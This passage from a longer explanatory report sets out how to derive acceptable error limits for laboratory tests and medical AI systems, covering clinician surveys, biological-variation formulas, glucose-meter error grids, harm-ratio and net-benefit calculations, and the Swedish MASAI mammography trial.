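The 2024 paper by Horvath and colleagues adds that simulations probably overestimate harm because they assume doctors act on every result that crosses a threshold. Real doctors know the patient, treat borderline results with caution and may repeat the test. This objection is reasonable for tests that doctors weigh against other evidence, but weaker for a person at home who has one meter and a dosing rule.

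### Asking clinicians what they would accept

The simulation can't determine what rate of wrong decisions is acceptable, so the obvious step is to ask the doctors who make them. Researchers asked 1,029 emergency physicians what risk they would accept of missing a serious heart problem when sending home a patient with chest pain. Horvath and colleagues report that 40% accepted a miss rate of 1% or higher and 55% accepted 0.5% or higher. The researchers concluded that doctors may expect a sensitivity of at least 99%. That figure is based on the opinions of doctors who disagreed with each other, and the survey did not include patients, who bear the risk.

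Other surveys approach the question from the side. Sandberg, in *Performance criteria based on how clinicians use laboratory tests*, explains that there is no point in asking doctors directly about quality specifications, because "they think laboratory tests are correct". Researchers instead describe a patient and ask how much a result would have to change before the doctor altered the treatment. They then calculate how precise the test must be for a change of that size to be real:

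**allowable imprecision = √[(change ÷ 1.41z)² − (within-person variation)²]**

The formula includes 1.41 (the square root of 2) because both the old and the new result contain error. The value of z depends on how certain the doctor should be that the change is real. It is 1.65 for 95% certainty and 0.84 for 80%. Within-person variation is the natural fluctuation in the level of the substance in one patient.

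Suppose a doctor would act on a 10% change in a substance that naturally varies by 3%. The test's allowable imprecision is then 3.1% if the doctor needs to be 95% certain of the change and 7.9% if 80% is enough, but nobody asked the doctor which level of certainty they needed. If the doctor would act on a 5% change, natural variation alone is too large for 95% certainty, so even a test with no imprecision could not provide it.

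The results of real surveys are just as unstable. For HbA1c, most simulations and statistical studies gave an allowable imprecision of 2% to 5%, but a survey of general practitioners in six countries gave limits of up to 9% at 95% certainty and up to 25% at 80% certainty. The doctors also tolerated much less error when patients seemed to be getting worse than when they seemed to be improving.

A deeper problem, according to Jones and colleagues, is that doctors know only the tests they have used, so they cannot say from experience whether a better one would help their patients. Their survey answers partly reflect what current tests achieve, and a limit based on them is in effect a state-of-the-art limit. Surveys may also record mistaken uses of test results. In one study that Jones and colleagues cite, doctors frequently treated changes in HbA1c as meaningful when measurement error alone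 could explain them.

### From allowable error to misclassified patients

As with cortisol, the right limit for beta-hydroxybutyrate depends on what doctors use the test for. They use it to diagnose diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and to check whether treatment is working. Horvath and colleagues report a study in which an imprecision of 21.5% was low enough to sort patients correctly into four diagnostic categories. Detecting a fall from 3 to 2.5 mmol/L with 95% probability required an imprecision of no more than 7%.

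Limits can also become outdated when treatment changes. Experts set the allowable total error for LDL cholesterol at 12% when doctors were aiming for much higher levels than they do now. In a more recent model, errors within the old limits on bias and imprecision could put up to 10% of patients in the wrong risk group.

A tighter allowable total error does not always mean fewer misclassified patients. Sun, Sampson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Analytical Performance Specifications for Clinical Laboratory Tests*, added bias and imprecision to four hypothetical tests and then to 14 real ones, using patient results from the US National Institutes of Health. They counted how many results moved across a cut-off. The two kinds of error did not simply add up, although the total error formula might lead one to expect that. Their effect depended on where the cut-off was and how many patients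 had abnormal values to begin with.

Tests with strict limits did not have low misclassification rates. Tests for electrolytes, which are dissolved salts such as sodium, had some of the highest. The best predictor of misclassification was the allowable error divided by the spread of values among patients. For example, most healthy people have sodium levels between 135 and 145 mmol/L. Even a 3% limit allows an error of about 4 mmol/L, which can move a patient's result from the middle of the healthy range almost to its edge.

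This work is a simulation and does not show how many misclassifications hurt patients. But it does give a good reason to state a limit as a number of misclassified patients, which doctors can judge, instead of a percentage error, which most can't.

Matters get more complicated when a result goes into a formula before anybody acts on it. The Model of End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) combines three blood tests into a score that doctors use to judge how urgently a patient needs a liver transplant. In its original version, the score is:

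**MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43**

INR measures blood clotting, and ln is the natural logarithm. Because of the logarithms, a given percentage error in a test changes the score by a fixed number of points. If all three tests read 5% high, the score rises by 1.2 points. If one reads high and another low, the errors partly cancel.

In *Analytical Performance Specifications for Input Variables* (2024), Andersen, Röttger and colleagues took the test results behind 6,093 consecutive MELD scores and added error up to the limits that biological variation would allow. Only 0.92% of scores changed by a point or more, but 5.5% of patients' samples moved to a different risk category, presumably because even a small change can push a score near a boundary into another category. In a worst-case data set, 3.26% of scores changed by at least a point. Fewer samples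 were reclassified at the laboratory's actual level of error.

Andersen and colleagues considered the limits acceptable for all uses of the score. They also found that other combinations of limits would work equally well, because a tighter limit on one input can make up for a looser one on another. They recommend that suppliers of AI models and the laboratories that provide their input data work out limits for each use, since limits suited to a doctor reading a single result may not work for a model that combines many.

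### Error grids and the glucose meter standard

Errors also need grading by severity, which William Clarke and colleagues did for glucose meters in 1987 with the error grid, a chart that plots the meter's reading against the true value. *Noninvasive Glucose Sensing In Vivo* describes its five zones:

- **A:** the reading is within 20% of the true value.
- **B:** the error is larger than 20% but would not lead to the wrong treatment.
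- **C:** the error would lead to unnecessary treatment.
- **D:** the reading looks normal but the true value is dangerously high or low.
- **E:** the reading is high when the true value is low, or the reverse, so the patient would get the opposite of the right treatment.

The zones classify errors by their consequences for the patient, so errors of the same size can fall in different zones. A reading of 280 mg/dL for a true value of 250 is in zone A. A reading of 80 for a true value of 50 is also wrong by 30, but it is in zone D because the patient would not know to eat sugar. The zones still depend on expert judgement. The consensus error grid, a revised version from 2000, used a survey of 100 endocrinologists, so it shares some of the weakness of other clinician surveys. But the endocrinologists were judging the danger of an error, which they know more about than the precision of an analyser.

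ISO 15197, the international standard for home glucose meters, combines a percentage limit with the consensus grid. The second edition, ISO's *In vitro diagnostic test systems* (2013), was confirmed by ISO in 2018 and is listed as current. *Accuracy and validation of a point-of-care blood glucose monitoring system*, which applied the standard to a meter for horses, gives both criteria. At least 95% of readings must be within 15 mg/dL of the reference value when glucose is below 100 mg/dL, and within 15% when it is 100 or above. Also, 99% of readings must fall in zones A and B of the grid. According to ISO (2013), this edition requires greater accuracy than the 2003 edition, particularly above 75 mg/dL. A third edition may follow. ISS's *In vitro diagnostic test systems*, a catalogue entry from Serbia's standards institute, shows that a ballot on a new draft began in January 2026.

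A meter without bias that only just meets the 15% limit has an imprecision of about 7.7%. Under the dosing rule from the worked example, at a true glucose of 200, about 41% of doses based on its readings would be wrong by at least one unit and 1.4% by at least two.

### The few errors that do most of the harm

A rule that 95% of results must be within a limit puts no restriction on the other 5%. The FDA generally expects new tests to meet such rules, and Krouwer (2021), in *A narrative review about regulatory acceptability standards for clinical assays*, regards this as their basic fault. A glucose meter could show 350 mg/dL when the true value is 30, and a patient whose glucose was already dangerously low might then inject insulin. Under the rule, that reading counts the same as one just outside the limit. Krouwer remarks that nobody would require surgeons to operate on the correct patient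 and organ just 95% of the time.

A meter's usual scatter can't be used to estimate how often it makes large errors. Krouwer gives the example of a meter with an imprecision of 2.4%, for which the bell curve predicts an error of 15% about once in five billion readings. Large errors happen far more often than that because they have other causes, such as too little blood on the test strip. Tests can undercount these errors because ISO 15197 allows testers to exclude a reading if the user noticed and documented a mistake, even though patients make the same mistakes at home.

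Krouwer also compared the number of adverse event reports with the number of readings. In 2020 the FDA's database received 228,073 reports about continuous glucose monitors, which patients wear and which take a reading every few minutes. The monitors took an estimated 233 billion readings that year, so there was about one report per million readings. But they had only about 2.2 million users, so there was roughly one report for every ten users. The share of users who were harmed must be lower, because not every report involves an injury and some people may have had several events. Still, as with contract clauses, a very low rate per reading can add up to a considerable risk per patient.

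The grid criterion in ISO 15197 partly addresses Krouwer's objection because it limits dangerous errors separately. But it sets no limit on the error in 1% of readings, which is about 15 a year for someone who tests four times a day.

Krouwer recommends using error grids for other tests too, so that more dangerous errors are permitted less often. Manufacturers should also report performance both with and without user errors, and never discard a result. Because a trial of a few hundred samples can easily miss a rare failure, they should look for possible causes of failure in advance, as aerospace engineers do. In failure mode and effects analysis, for example, engineers list each way a device could go wrong, work out what would follow and decide how to prevent it. These methods address errors that a limit based on ordinary scatter leaves out, although they don't produce an error limit themselves.

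But rejecting a device can also do harm. Krouwer imagines a meter that fails ISO 15197 but costs far less than any other. People who could not afford a meter before would probably be better off with this one than with none. A limit that protects patients who already have a good meter could therefore hurt those who don't. The same problem arises when a limit rules out an AI adviser where there is no doctor.

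## Deriving a tolerable AI error rate from harms and benefits

An AI adviser that misses more disease than a good doctor may still be better than no adviser, so an outcome-based limit has to compare the system with what would happen without it. For a system that answers yes or no, the comparison takes only a few lines of arithmetic, but it is difficult to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed case.

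### Expected harm per case

A system's errors do the following harm on average:

**expected harm per case = prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) × harm of a false negative + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity) × harm of a false positive**

Prevalence is the share of cases that really have the problem. The limit is that expected harm with the AI must not exceed expected harm from whatever happens to these cases now. If a professional reviews the AI's output, the sensitivity and specificity should be those of the AI and the professional together, since the errors that remain after review are the ones that affect patients.

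In an invented example, doctors read 10,000 scans, of which 200 (2%) show a disease. With a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, they miss 30 cases and raise 980 false alarms. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as 50, the present harm is 30 × 50 + 980 = 2,480 units.

A hospital is considering an AI system with a specificity of 85%. It would raise 1,470 false alarms at one unit each, which leaves 2,480 − 1,470 = 1,010 units for misses. At 50 units per miss, the system can miss about 20 of the 200 cases of disease, so its sensitivity has to be about 90%.

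If a miss is only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the present harm is 1,580 units. Subtracting 1,470 units for the same false alarms leaves 110, enough for five misses, so the required sensitivity rises to about 97%.

The AI has to find more disease when missing a disease matters less, because it raises 490 more false alarms than the doctors and has to make up for them by avoiding misses. At a ratio of 50, ten fewer misses than the doctors is enough. At a ratio of 20, it needs about 25 fewer, and the doctors miss only 30. Below a ratio of about 16, even a system that never missed a disease would fail.

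The effect is reversed for an AI that raises fewer false alarms than the doctors. One rearrangement of the formula covers both situations:

**required sensitivity = present sensitivity + [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence] × (present specificity − AI specificity) ÷ harm ratio**

| One miss is as bad as | Sensitivity needed if AI specificity is 85% | Sensitivity needed if AI specificity is 95% |
|---|---|---|
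| 10 false alarms | impossible | 61% |
| 20 false alarms | 97% | 73% |
| 50 false alarms | 90% | 80% |
| 200 false alarms | 86% | 84% |

A supplier would therefore want a high ratio if its system raises many false alarms and a low one if it misses many cases, which is a good reason to fix the ratio before anyone sees the system's results.

The limit also depends heavily on the present pathway. Suppose nobody reads scans in a remote district, so all 200 diseases go unnoticed. At a ratio of 50 the present harm is 10,000 units, and an AI with 85% specificity would pass with a sensitivity of only 15%. But it would tell 170 ill people that they are clear, and the calculation should also include the harm to any who would otherwise have travelled to a hospital. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, give a less extreme example with skin cancer.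 An AI that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner may need less accuracy.

### The probability at which to act

Doctors face the same trade-off when they have to decide whether to treat one patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected benefit to a patient who may be ill exceeds the expected harm to a patient who may not be. Pauker and Kassirer turned this into a formula, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give as:

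**threshold probability = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)**

Treatment makes an ill patient better off by B and a healthy patient worse off by H. B is therefore the harm of a miss, H is the harm of a false alarm, and B/H is the harm ratio. A ratio of 9 gives a threshold of 10%, a ratio of 20 gives 4.8%, and a ratio of 50 gives just under 2%.

People can check whether they really believe their ratio by considering what they would do if no test existed. In the worked example, 2% of patients are ill, so a ratio of 50 puts the threshold just below the average patient's risk. Without a test, a person with that ratio should prefer sending all 10,000 people for follow-up (9,800 units of harm) to sending nobody (10,000 units). Anyone who finds that preference absurd has a ratio below 49.

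Pauker and Kassirer later argued, in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), that a test is worth doing only when the risk of disease lies between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. If an AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, and treatment is justified above a 10% risk, then, ignoring the cost of using it, the AI is worth consulting only when the doctor's own estimate of the risk is between about 2% and 49%. Outside that range, its answer, right or wrong, should not change the treatment.

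Part of the harm ratio can come from clinical trials. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) describe a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and gives 1% of patients a serious side effect. If a heart attack and the side effect are equally bad, treatment breaks even for a patient with a 10% risk of heart attack, because the drug lowers that risk by 1 percentage point and adds a 1% risk of the side effect. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. These figures serve the same purpose as the insulin dosing rule in the glucose simulations. Only the relative badness of the two events is a value judgment, and Djulbegovic and colleagues include it as a separate multiplier. For a patient who considers the side effect twice as bad as a heart attack, the threshold doubles.

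Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same event twice. If an AI predicts a future blood clot, the clot is both the predicted event and the harm that treatment should prevent. They avoid this by taking the patient's underlying condition as certain and setting a threshold for the risk of the event.

### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin used the threshold to compare whole systems in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They start with the share of all cases that a system correctly flags and subtract its false alarms, each weighted by how bad it is relative to a miss:

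**net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × [threshold ÷ (1 − threshold)]**

The last factor is one divided by the harm ratio. For the doctors in the worked example, net benefit at a ratio of 50 is 0.85 × 0.02 − 0.10 × 0.98 ÷ 50 = 0.0150. Per 10,000 scans, this is equivalent to finding 150 of the 200 cases of disease with no false alarms. The AI with 85% specificity has the same net benefit at 90% sensitivity, which was also its limit under the harm formula. The two formulas always rank systems in the same order.

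The advantage of net benefit is that people can plot it across a range of thresholds as a decision curve. Vickers and colleagues illustrate it with 100 men who have a raised level of prostate-specific antigen, a possible sign of prostate cancer. Ten of them have a high-grade cancer that benefits from early treatment. Doctors could biopsy all 100 men, or they could use a second test with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90% and biopsy only the 13 men it flags.

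The second test avoids 81 unnecessary biopsies but misses six cancers. It is therefore better than biopsying everyone if a missed cancer is less than 13.5 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which corresponds to a biopsy threshold above about a 7% risk of cancer. A father of young children might reasonably prefer the biopsy, and an older man who dislikes invasive procedures might prefer the test.

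Vickers and colleagues also include a statistical model that combines several markers. It did better than both of these options at every threshold above 2% or 3%, and they consider lower thresholds implausible for prostate biopsy. The two men could therefore agree to use the model even if they disagreed about how bad a missed cancer is.

### Setting minimum accuracy before a study

Researchers rarely say beforehand how accurate a test needs to be. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies, in which only 12% tested any hypothesis related to their aim.

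Korevaar and colleagues propose deriving a test's minimum accuracy from how doctors will use it. Researchers describe the current clinical pathway and the test's place in it, estimate the prevalence of the condition, and trace what happens to patients after each result. They then ask how many false negatives and false positives would be acceptable among 100 patients, and convert the answers into a minimum sensitivity and a minimum specificity. A minimum sensitivity alone is worthless if the developer can adjust the system's cut-off, because a system that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100%.

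The worked example concerns children with sore throats. About 35 in 100 have a bacterial infection that calls for antibiotics, and the rest have a virus. A French team wanted to know whether doctors could decide whom to treat using simple rules about symptoms instead of a laboratory test. Experts had suggested a sensitivity of 80% to 90%, so the team chose 85%, which means treating about 30 of the 35 children with a bacterial infection. Doctors were giving antibiotics to at least 60 children in 100, and the team wanted no more than 40. That left at most 10 prescriptions for the 65 children with a virus, which set the minimum specificity at about 85%. None of the six rules passed, although one narrowly failed only because of statistical uncertainty.

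This is clear and easy to check, but both starting points are opinions. In another survey that Korevaar and colleagues mention, 67 of 84 paediatricians were willing to miss no more than 5% of these infections. With a sensitivity of 95% and the same cap on prescriptions, the minimum specificity would rise to about 90%.

Separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity can also lead to a worse choice than the harm formula. A rule with 84% sensitivity and 99% specificity would fail the French criteria, while a rule with 85% for both would just pass. Yet for every 290 or so children, the first rule would miss one more infection but lead to 26 fewer unnecessary prescriptions. The first rule is better unless a missed infection is more than 26 times as bad as an unnecessary prescription.

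The same problem affects the advice of Korevaar and colleagues that a replacement test should usually be at least as good as the old one in both sensitivity and specificity. In the scan example, an AI with 99% sensitivity and 89% specificity would fail because the doctors' specificity is 90%. It would miss 2 diseases instead of 30 but raise 98 more false alarms, and hardly anyone would reject that trade. The advice does stop people from using a large gain on one kind of error to excuse a large loss on the other.

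Another approach, by Pepe and colleagues, takes the threshold from accepted practice. If doctors already send people for a colonoscopy when a certain share of them turn out to have cancer or its precursors, then at least that share of the people who test positive on a new test should have the disease. At a prevalence of 2% and a threshold of 10%, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity) must be at least 5.4. The AI with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity passes, with a ratio of 6.0. So does a system that finds only 6% of people with the disease and flags 1% of those without it, which is why Korevaar and colleagues note that the method needs a further restriction.

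A borrowed limit can also carry over an old method's failures. Doctors commonly accept a strategy for ruling out a clot in the lungs if no more than 3% of the patients it clears have a clot in the next three months. The 3% is the failure rate after an older imaging test, pulmonary angiography, so it is in effect a state-of-the-art limit, even though it counts harm to patients.

### The Swedish mammography trial

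There is now direct evidence of how AI affects patients' outcomes in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main result of MASAI, a Swedish trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI.

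Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as European guidelines recommend. With AI, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, about nine in ten of the total, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scored 8 or more. Radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests, but they had instructions to recall those in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false positive.

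The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. The trial's registration, *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021), defines success as an interval-cancer rate with AI no more than 20% higher than without it. This 20% is the margin of a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the existing one.

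The margin limits errors by the software and radiologists together. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, explain it as a balance between interval cancers and the radiologists' workload, but they give no calculation. The trial's figures allow a rough estimate. Without AI, 1.76 women in 1,000 had an interval cancer, so a 20% increase would be about 35 more per 100,000 women. AI saved about 92,000 readings per 100,000 women, or some 1,800 hours at the 50 readings an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. The margin would therefore allow up to one additional interval cancer for every 52 hours of radiologists' time saved. Some people would consider that too little time to justify a cancer, while others would reply that a country short of radiologists could use the hours to find cancers elsewhere.

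The trial also set a minimum for cancers found at screening. After 80,000 women, the researchers could have stopped it if radiologists using AI were finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, against an expected 5 without AI. Lång and colleagues call this the lowest acceptable limit for safety. It served as an emergency stop for the trial but would be a poor limit for routine use, because a programme just above it could be finding almost 40% fewer cancers than usual.

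Gommers and colleagues did not need this tolerance, because they found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). An increase of 20% is therefore unlikely, but the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and screening with AI took 44.2% fewer readings.

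With higher sensitivity and equal specificity, expected harm is lower at every harm ratio, so there is no need to choose one. But the formula leaves out overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have made the woman ill. Treating such a cancer only harms her, yet the trial counts it as a correct result. Sensitivity here is the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, so it rises with every additional cancer found, whether or not the finding helps. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, the extra detections would have raised sensitivity from about 74% to 78%.

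Some of the extra cancers may be of this kind. Among the first 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues report 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. In situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and low-grade ones may never do so. Invasive cancers also increased, from 165 without AI to 184 with it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the additional detections as a real benefit because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes.

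This is plausible, but screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within about two years. Some may have been dangerous cancers that radiologists caught early, and only later screening rounds can show how many. A complete limit for screening would include a third term for the harm of overdiagnosis.

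Lång and colleagues also report figures relevant to replacing radiologists. Among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, screening found six cancers, one for every 5,000 readings. If no radiologist had read these mammograms, the programme would have saved about 600 hours and missed up to six of the 244 cancers it found with AI. That is about 100 hours saved per missed cancer, more than in the worst case that the trial's margin would accept. The researchers did not test this approach, and they say that letting AI read alone raises unresolved legal and ethical questions.

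A direct trial was feasible here because it aimed to rule out a 20% increase in a fairly common event. A 10% margin would have required roughly four times as many women. Even so, nearly five years passed between the first screening and the publication of the main result. That result applies to one version of one product, used with one make of mammography machine at one reading centre. The researchers plan to store the mammograms and run newer versions of the software on them. This would show how the new software scores old images, but not how radiologists would respond to it.

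### How far reasonable harm ratios differ

Where an AI is better at avoiding one kind of error and worse at the other, somebody has to choose a ratio between the harms of the two errors. Health economists could try to measure those harms in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. *Disutility associated with cancer screening programs*, a systematic review, found that estimates of the loss from a false positive in breast screening range from 0 to 0.26 QALYs. If a missed cancer is assumed to lose the patient five QALYs, a loss of 0.1 per false positive makes a missed cancer 50 times as harmful, and a loss of 0.25 makes it 20 times as harmful. Both ratios in the worked example fit within the published estimates, and they led to required sensitivities of 90% and 97%.

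Asking people directly produces much higher ratios. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, 75 patients and 50 professionals chose between two versions of a bowel scan, one of which found more cancers but produced more false positives. The median participant accepted 2,250 additional false positives for each additional cancer found. Patients accepted about 4,250 and professionals about 1,250, and a quarter of participants would not trade at all. For polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, the median was only six.

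These answers are hard to use as they stand. The scenario had one cancer in 500 people, so sending everyone straight to follow-up would mean 499 false alarms per cancer. Anyone who would accept 1,250 false alarms per cancer should therefore prefer to skip the scan and send everyone to follow-up. Some participants may prefer that, but it seems more likely that people find it hard to weigh a cancer against thousands of unnecessary procedures.

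Some people do not weigh harms against benefits at all. Dennison, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening*, asked two samples of the British public to choose between screening programmes with different benefits and harms. About two thirds belonged to a group that mostly chose screening whatever its harms, and that would probably take part even if it had no benefits. Around a quarter weighed the two. In another British survey, *People's willingness to accept overdetection in cancer screening*, the median acceptable level of overdiagnosis ranged from 113 to 313 per 1,000 people screened, depending on the cancer and the benefit. Between 4% and 7% of respondents would accept none.

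Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a harm ratio assumes a patient's death and the efficient running of a health service can be measured on the same scale, which some philosophers deny. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* makes the related practical objection that in most applications nobody can measure the profit from a correct decision or the loss from a wrong one.

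Vickers and colleagues answer that nobody can act on a prediction without a threshold. If a model gives a patient a 40% risk and nobody knows whether that is high or low, the model is of no use. Their answer seems right. A hospital that installs the AI with 490 more false alarms and ten fewer misses is acting as if a miss were at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has considered the figure. Stating the ratio at least lets patients object to it, but the answer does not tell the hospital which ratio to use.

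The hospital often doesn't need an exact ratio. Suppose the AI has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 85%. Compared with the doctors, it misses 20 fewer diseases and raises 490 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss is more than 24.5 times as bad as a false alarm. People who put the ratio at 30, 50 and 200 can all approve it. If their ratios were instead spread around 24.5, some would approve it and others wouldn't, and more data on the AI's accuracy wouldn't settle that disagreement about values.

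A system could also give a probability and let each patient apply their own threshold. This suits advice better than automatic sorting, where one cut-off applies to everybody. It works only if the probabilities are right. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction by ten would leave a model's ranking of patients unchanged. But a man with a 40% risk of cancer would be told it was 4% and might refuse a biopsy.

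Korevaar and colleagues suggest that patients or their advocates could help weigh the consequences of errors. This is sensible because trials can show what happens after each kind of error, but the people who live with the errors can judge better than the supplier how bad they are.

### When prevalence changes

Even with an agreed ratio, a limit derived for one clinic may be wrong for another. Suppose a hospital approves the AI with 90% sensitivity and 85% specificity at a prevalence of 2%, then uses it in a population where only 1% have the disease. Per 10,000 scans and at a ratio of 50, the AI causes 1,985 units of harm and the doctors cause 1,740, because fewer ill people benefit from the AI's higher sensitivity and more healthy people receive its false alarms. To do no more harm than the doctors at a prevalence of 1%, an AI with this specificity needs a sensitivity of 95%. At 0.5%, even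 100% sensitivity would not be enough.

Korevaar and colleagues emphasise that accuracy also varies with the setting. Patients in a general practice may have earlier and less obvious disease than those in a specialist hospital, so the AI's sensitivity may fall along with the prevalence. Recalculating the limit with the old sensitivity would then make the system look safer than it is.

To account for changes in prevalence, the specification can state the range in which the limit applies. For this AI and a ratio of 50, that range is a prevalence of about 2% or more. The hospital has to measure accuracy again in the new setting.

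### When the harms fall on different people

Adding up harms can hide who suffers them. Suppose that 20 of the 200 people with the disease belong to a minority in whom it looks unusual. The doctors miss 15% of cases in both groups, which means 27 people in the majority and 3 in the minority. An AI misses 9 in the majority and 10 in the minority. Its overall sensitivity is 90.5%, so it passes the limit at a ratio of 50, although it misses half of the cases in the minority. A separate limit for each group would prevent this if someone has identified the group and tested the AI on enough of its members. In the Swedish trial, the gain in sensitivity was similar across age groups and levels of breast density.

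In other fields, the two kinds of error may hurt entirely different people. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues name fraud detection as an area that resembles cancer screening, since fraud is rare and the two errors do different harm. Imagine a benefits office that pays 10,000 claims without checking them, of which 100 are fraudulent and cost the public €2,000 each. An AI with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% would flag 80 of the fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones. (These numbers are also invented.)

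If a caseworker looks at each flagged file before anything happens to the claimant, a false alarm might cost €50 in staff time. The office prevents €160,000 in fraud and spends about €25,000 on false alarms. If the office instead stops payment automatically, an honest family may fall behind on its rent. If that harm is valued at €1,000, the 495 false alarms do €495,000 of damage, so the office should not use the system this way. To break even, it could wrongly flag no more than 160 honest claimants, which requires a specificity of 98.4%.

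The office could meet that limit and still treat people unfairly. Taxpayers would each gain a few cents, while 160 honest families went without money they were entitled to. A company that checks its own contracts does not have this problem, because it pays for both the clauses it misses and the lawyers' time spent on false alarms. A separate cap on false positives, or a rule that payments continue until a person has examined the file, would protect honest claimants better than a limit on total harm.

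Many people also think it is worse to punish an innocent person than to let a guilty one go. If wrongly stopping a payment is twice as bad as missing a fraud, the harm ratio is one half and the threshold probability is 67%. The office could then stop payments only if at least two out of three flagged claims were fraudulent, but with the AI's original accuracy, about one in seven would be.

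## Limits derived from natural variation, in patients and among professionals

People who agree on how accurate an AI system is can still set different limits for it because they disagree about how bad a missed case is. The second Milan model avoids this dispute by basing limits on natural variation instead of harm. The level of almost any substance in the blood rises and falls from week to week, even in a healthy person, and doctors have to allow for that whatever the laboratory does. If the laboratory's error is small compared with this natural variation, reducing it further will hardly change the results doctors see.

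In *Criteria for assigning laboratory measurands to models for analytical performance specifications*, Ceriotti, Fernandez-Calle and colleagues recommend basing limits on natural variation for substances that stay at a steady level in the body. Their examples include sodium, potassium and creatinine, a waste product whose level shows how well the kidneys are working.

### How the limits follow from the variation

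Suppose a patient's creatinine varies by 6% around its usual level. This is the within-person variation. The analyser adds scatter of its own, and because the two are independent, they combine through their squares:

**total scatter = √(within-person variation² + imprecision²)**

If a patient's own level varies by 6% and the measurement has an imprecision of 3%, the total variation is √(36 + 9) = 6.7%, about 12% more than the patient's own. For any substance, imprecision of half the within-person variation adds 12% to the total, because √(1 + 0.25) = 1.12. Imprecision equal to the within-person variation would add 41%, and imprecision of a quarter of that variation would add 3%.

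One half has been the usual limit since the 1976 Aspen conference. Sandberg, Coskun and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical performance specifications based on biological variation data*, call the resulting 12% arbitrary and suggest that people may have chosen one half because it was a "nice and easy" number.

The limit for bias needs a different derivation, because a constant error shifts everyone's result in the same direction without adding scatter. A reference range normally covers the middle 95% of healthy people, leaving 2.5% above it and 2.5% below. On a bell curve, the upper limit is 1.96 standard deviations above the average. The results come from different people on different days, so this standard deviation combines within-person variation with between-person variation, the spread of people's usual levels.

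If a method reads too high by a quarter of that standard deviation, healthy people cross the upper limit when they are only 1.96 − 0.25 = 1.71 standard deviations above the average. About 4.4% of healthy people then exceed the upper limit, and the share below the lower limit falls to 1.4%.

The quarter comes from a 1988 paper by Gowans and colleagues, who wanted all the laboratories in a region to be able to share one reference range. They accepted bias that put up to 4.6% of healthy people outside a limit. A laboratory that works out its reference range from 120 healthy people cannot place the limits exactly, and chance alone is unlikely to put much more than 4.6% outside one. They therefore allowed bias to have as large an effect as the uncertainty in the range itself. Oosterhuis and Sandberg's *Proposal for the modification of the conventional model for establishing performance specifications*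 (2015) gives the bias this strictly allows as 0.275 standard deviations, which is usually rounded down to a quarter.

In 1993 Callum Fraser and Per Hyltoft Petersen put the two limits into the total error formula:

**allowable total error = 1.65 × ½ × within-person variation + ¼ × √(within-person variation² + between-person variation²)**

For a substance with a within-person variation of 6% and a between-person variation of 15%, the limits are:

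- allowable imprecision: 6 ÷ 2 = 3%
- allowable bias: √(36 + 225) ÷ 4 = 4.0%
- allowable total error: 1.65 × 3 + 4.0 = 9.0%

These are the "desirable" limits. According to *Analytical performance specifications in clinical chemistry*, Fraser added two more sets because the desirable limits were unrealistic for some substances. The "minimum" limits are one and a half times as wide and the "optimal" limits half as wide, so the allowable total error in the example could be 13.5% (minimum), 9.0% (desirable) or 4.5% (optimal). A laboratory that measures its own performance before choosing among the three sets can usually find one it meets.

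### Where the variation figures come from

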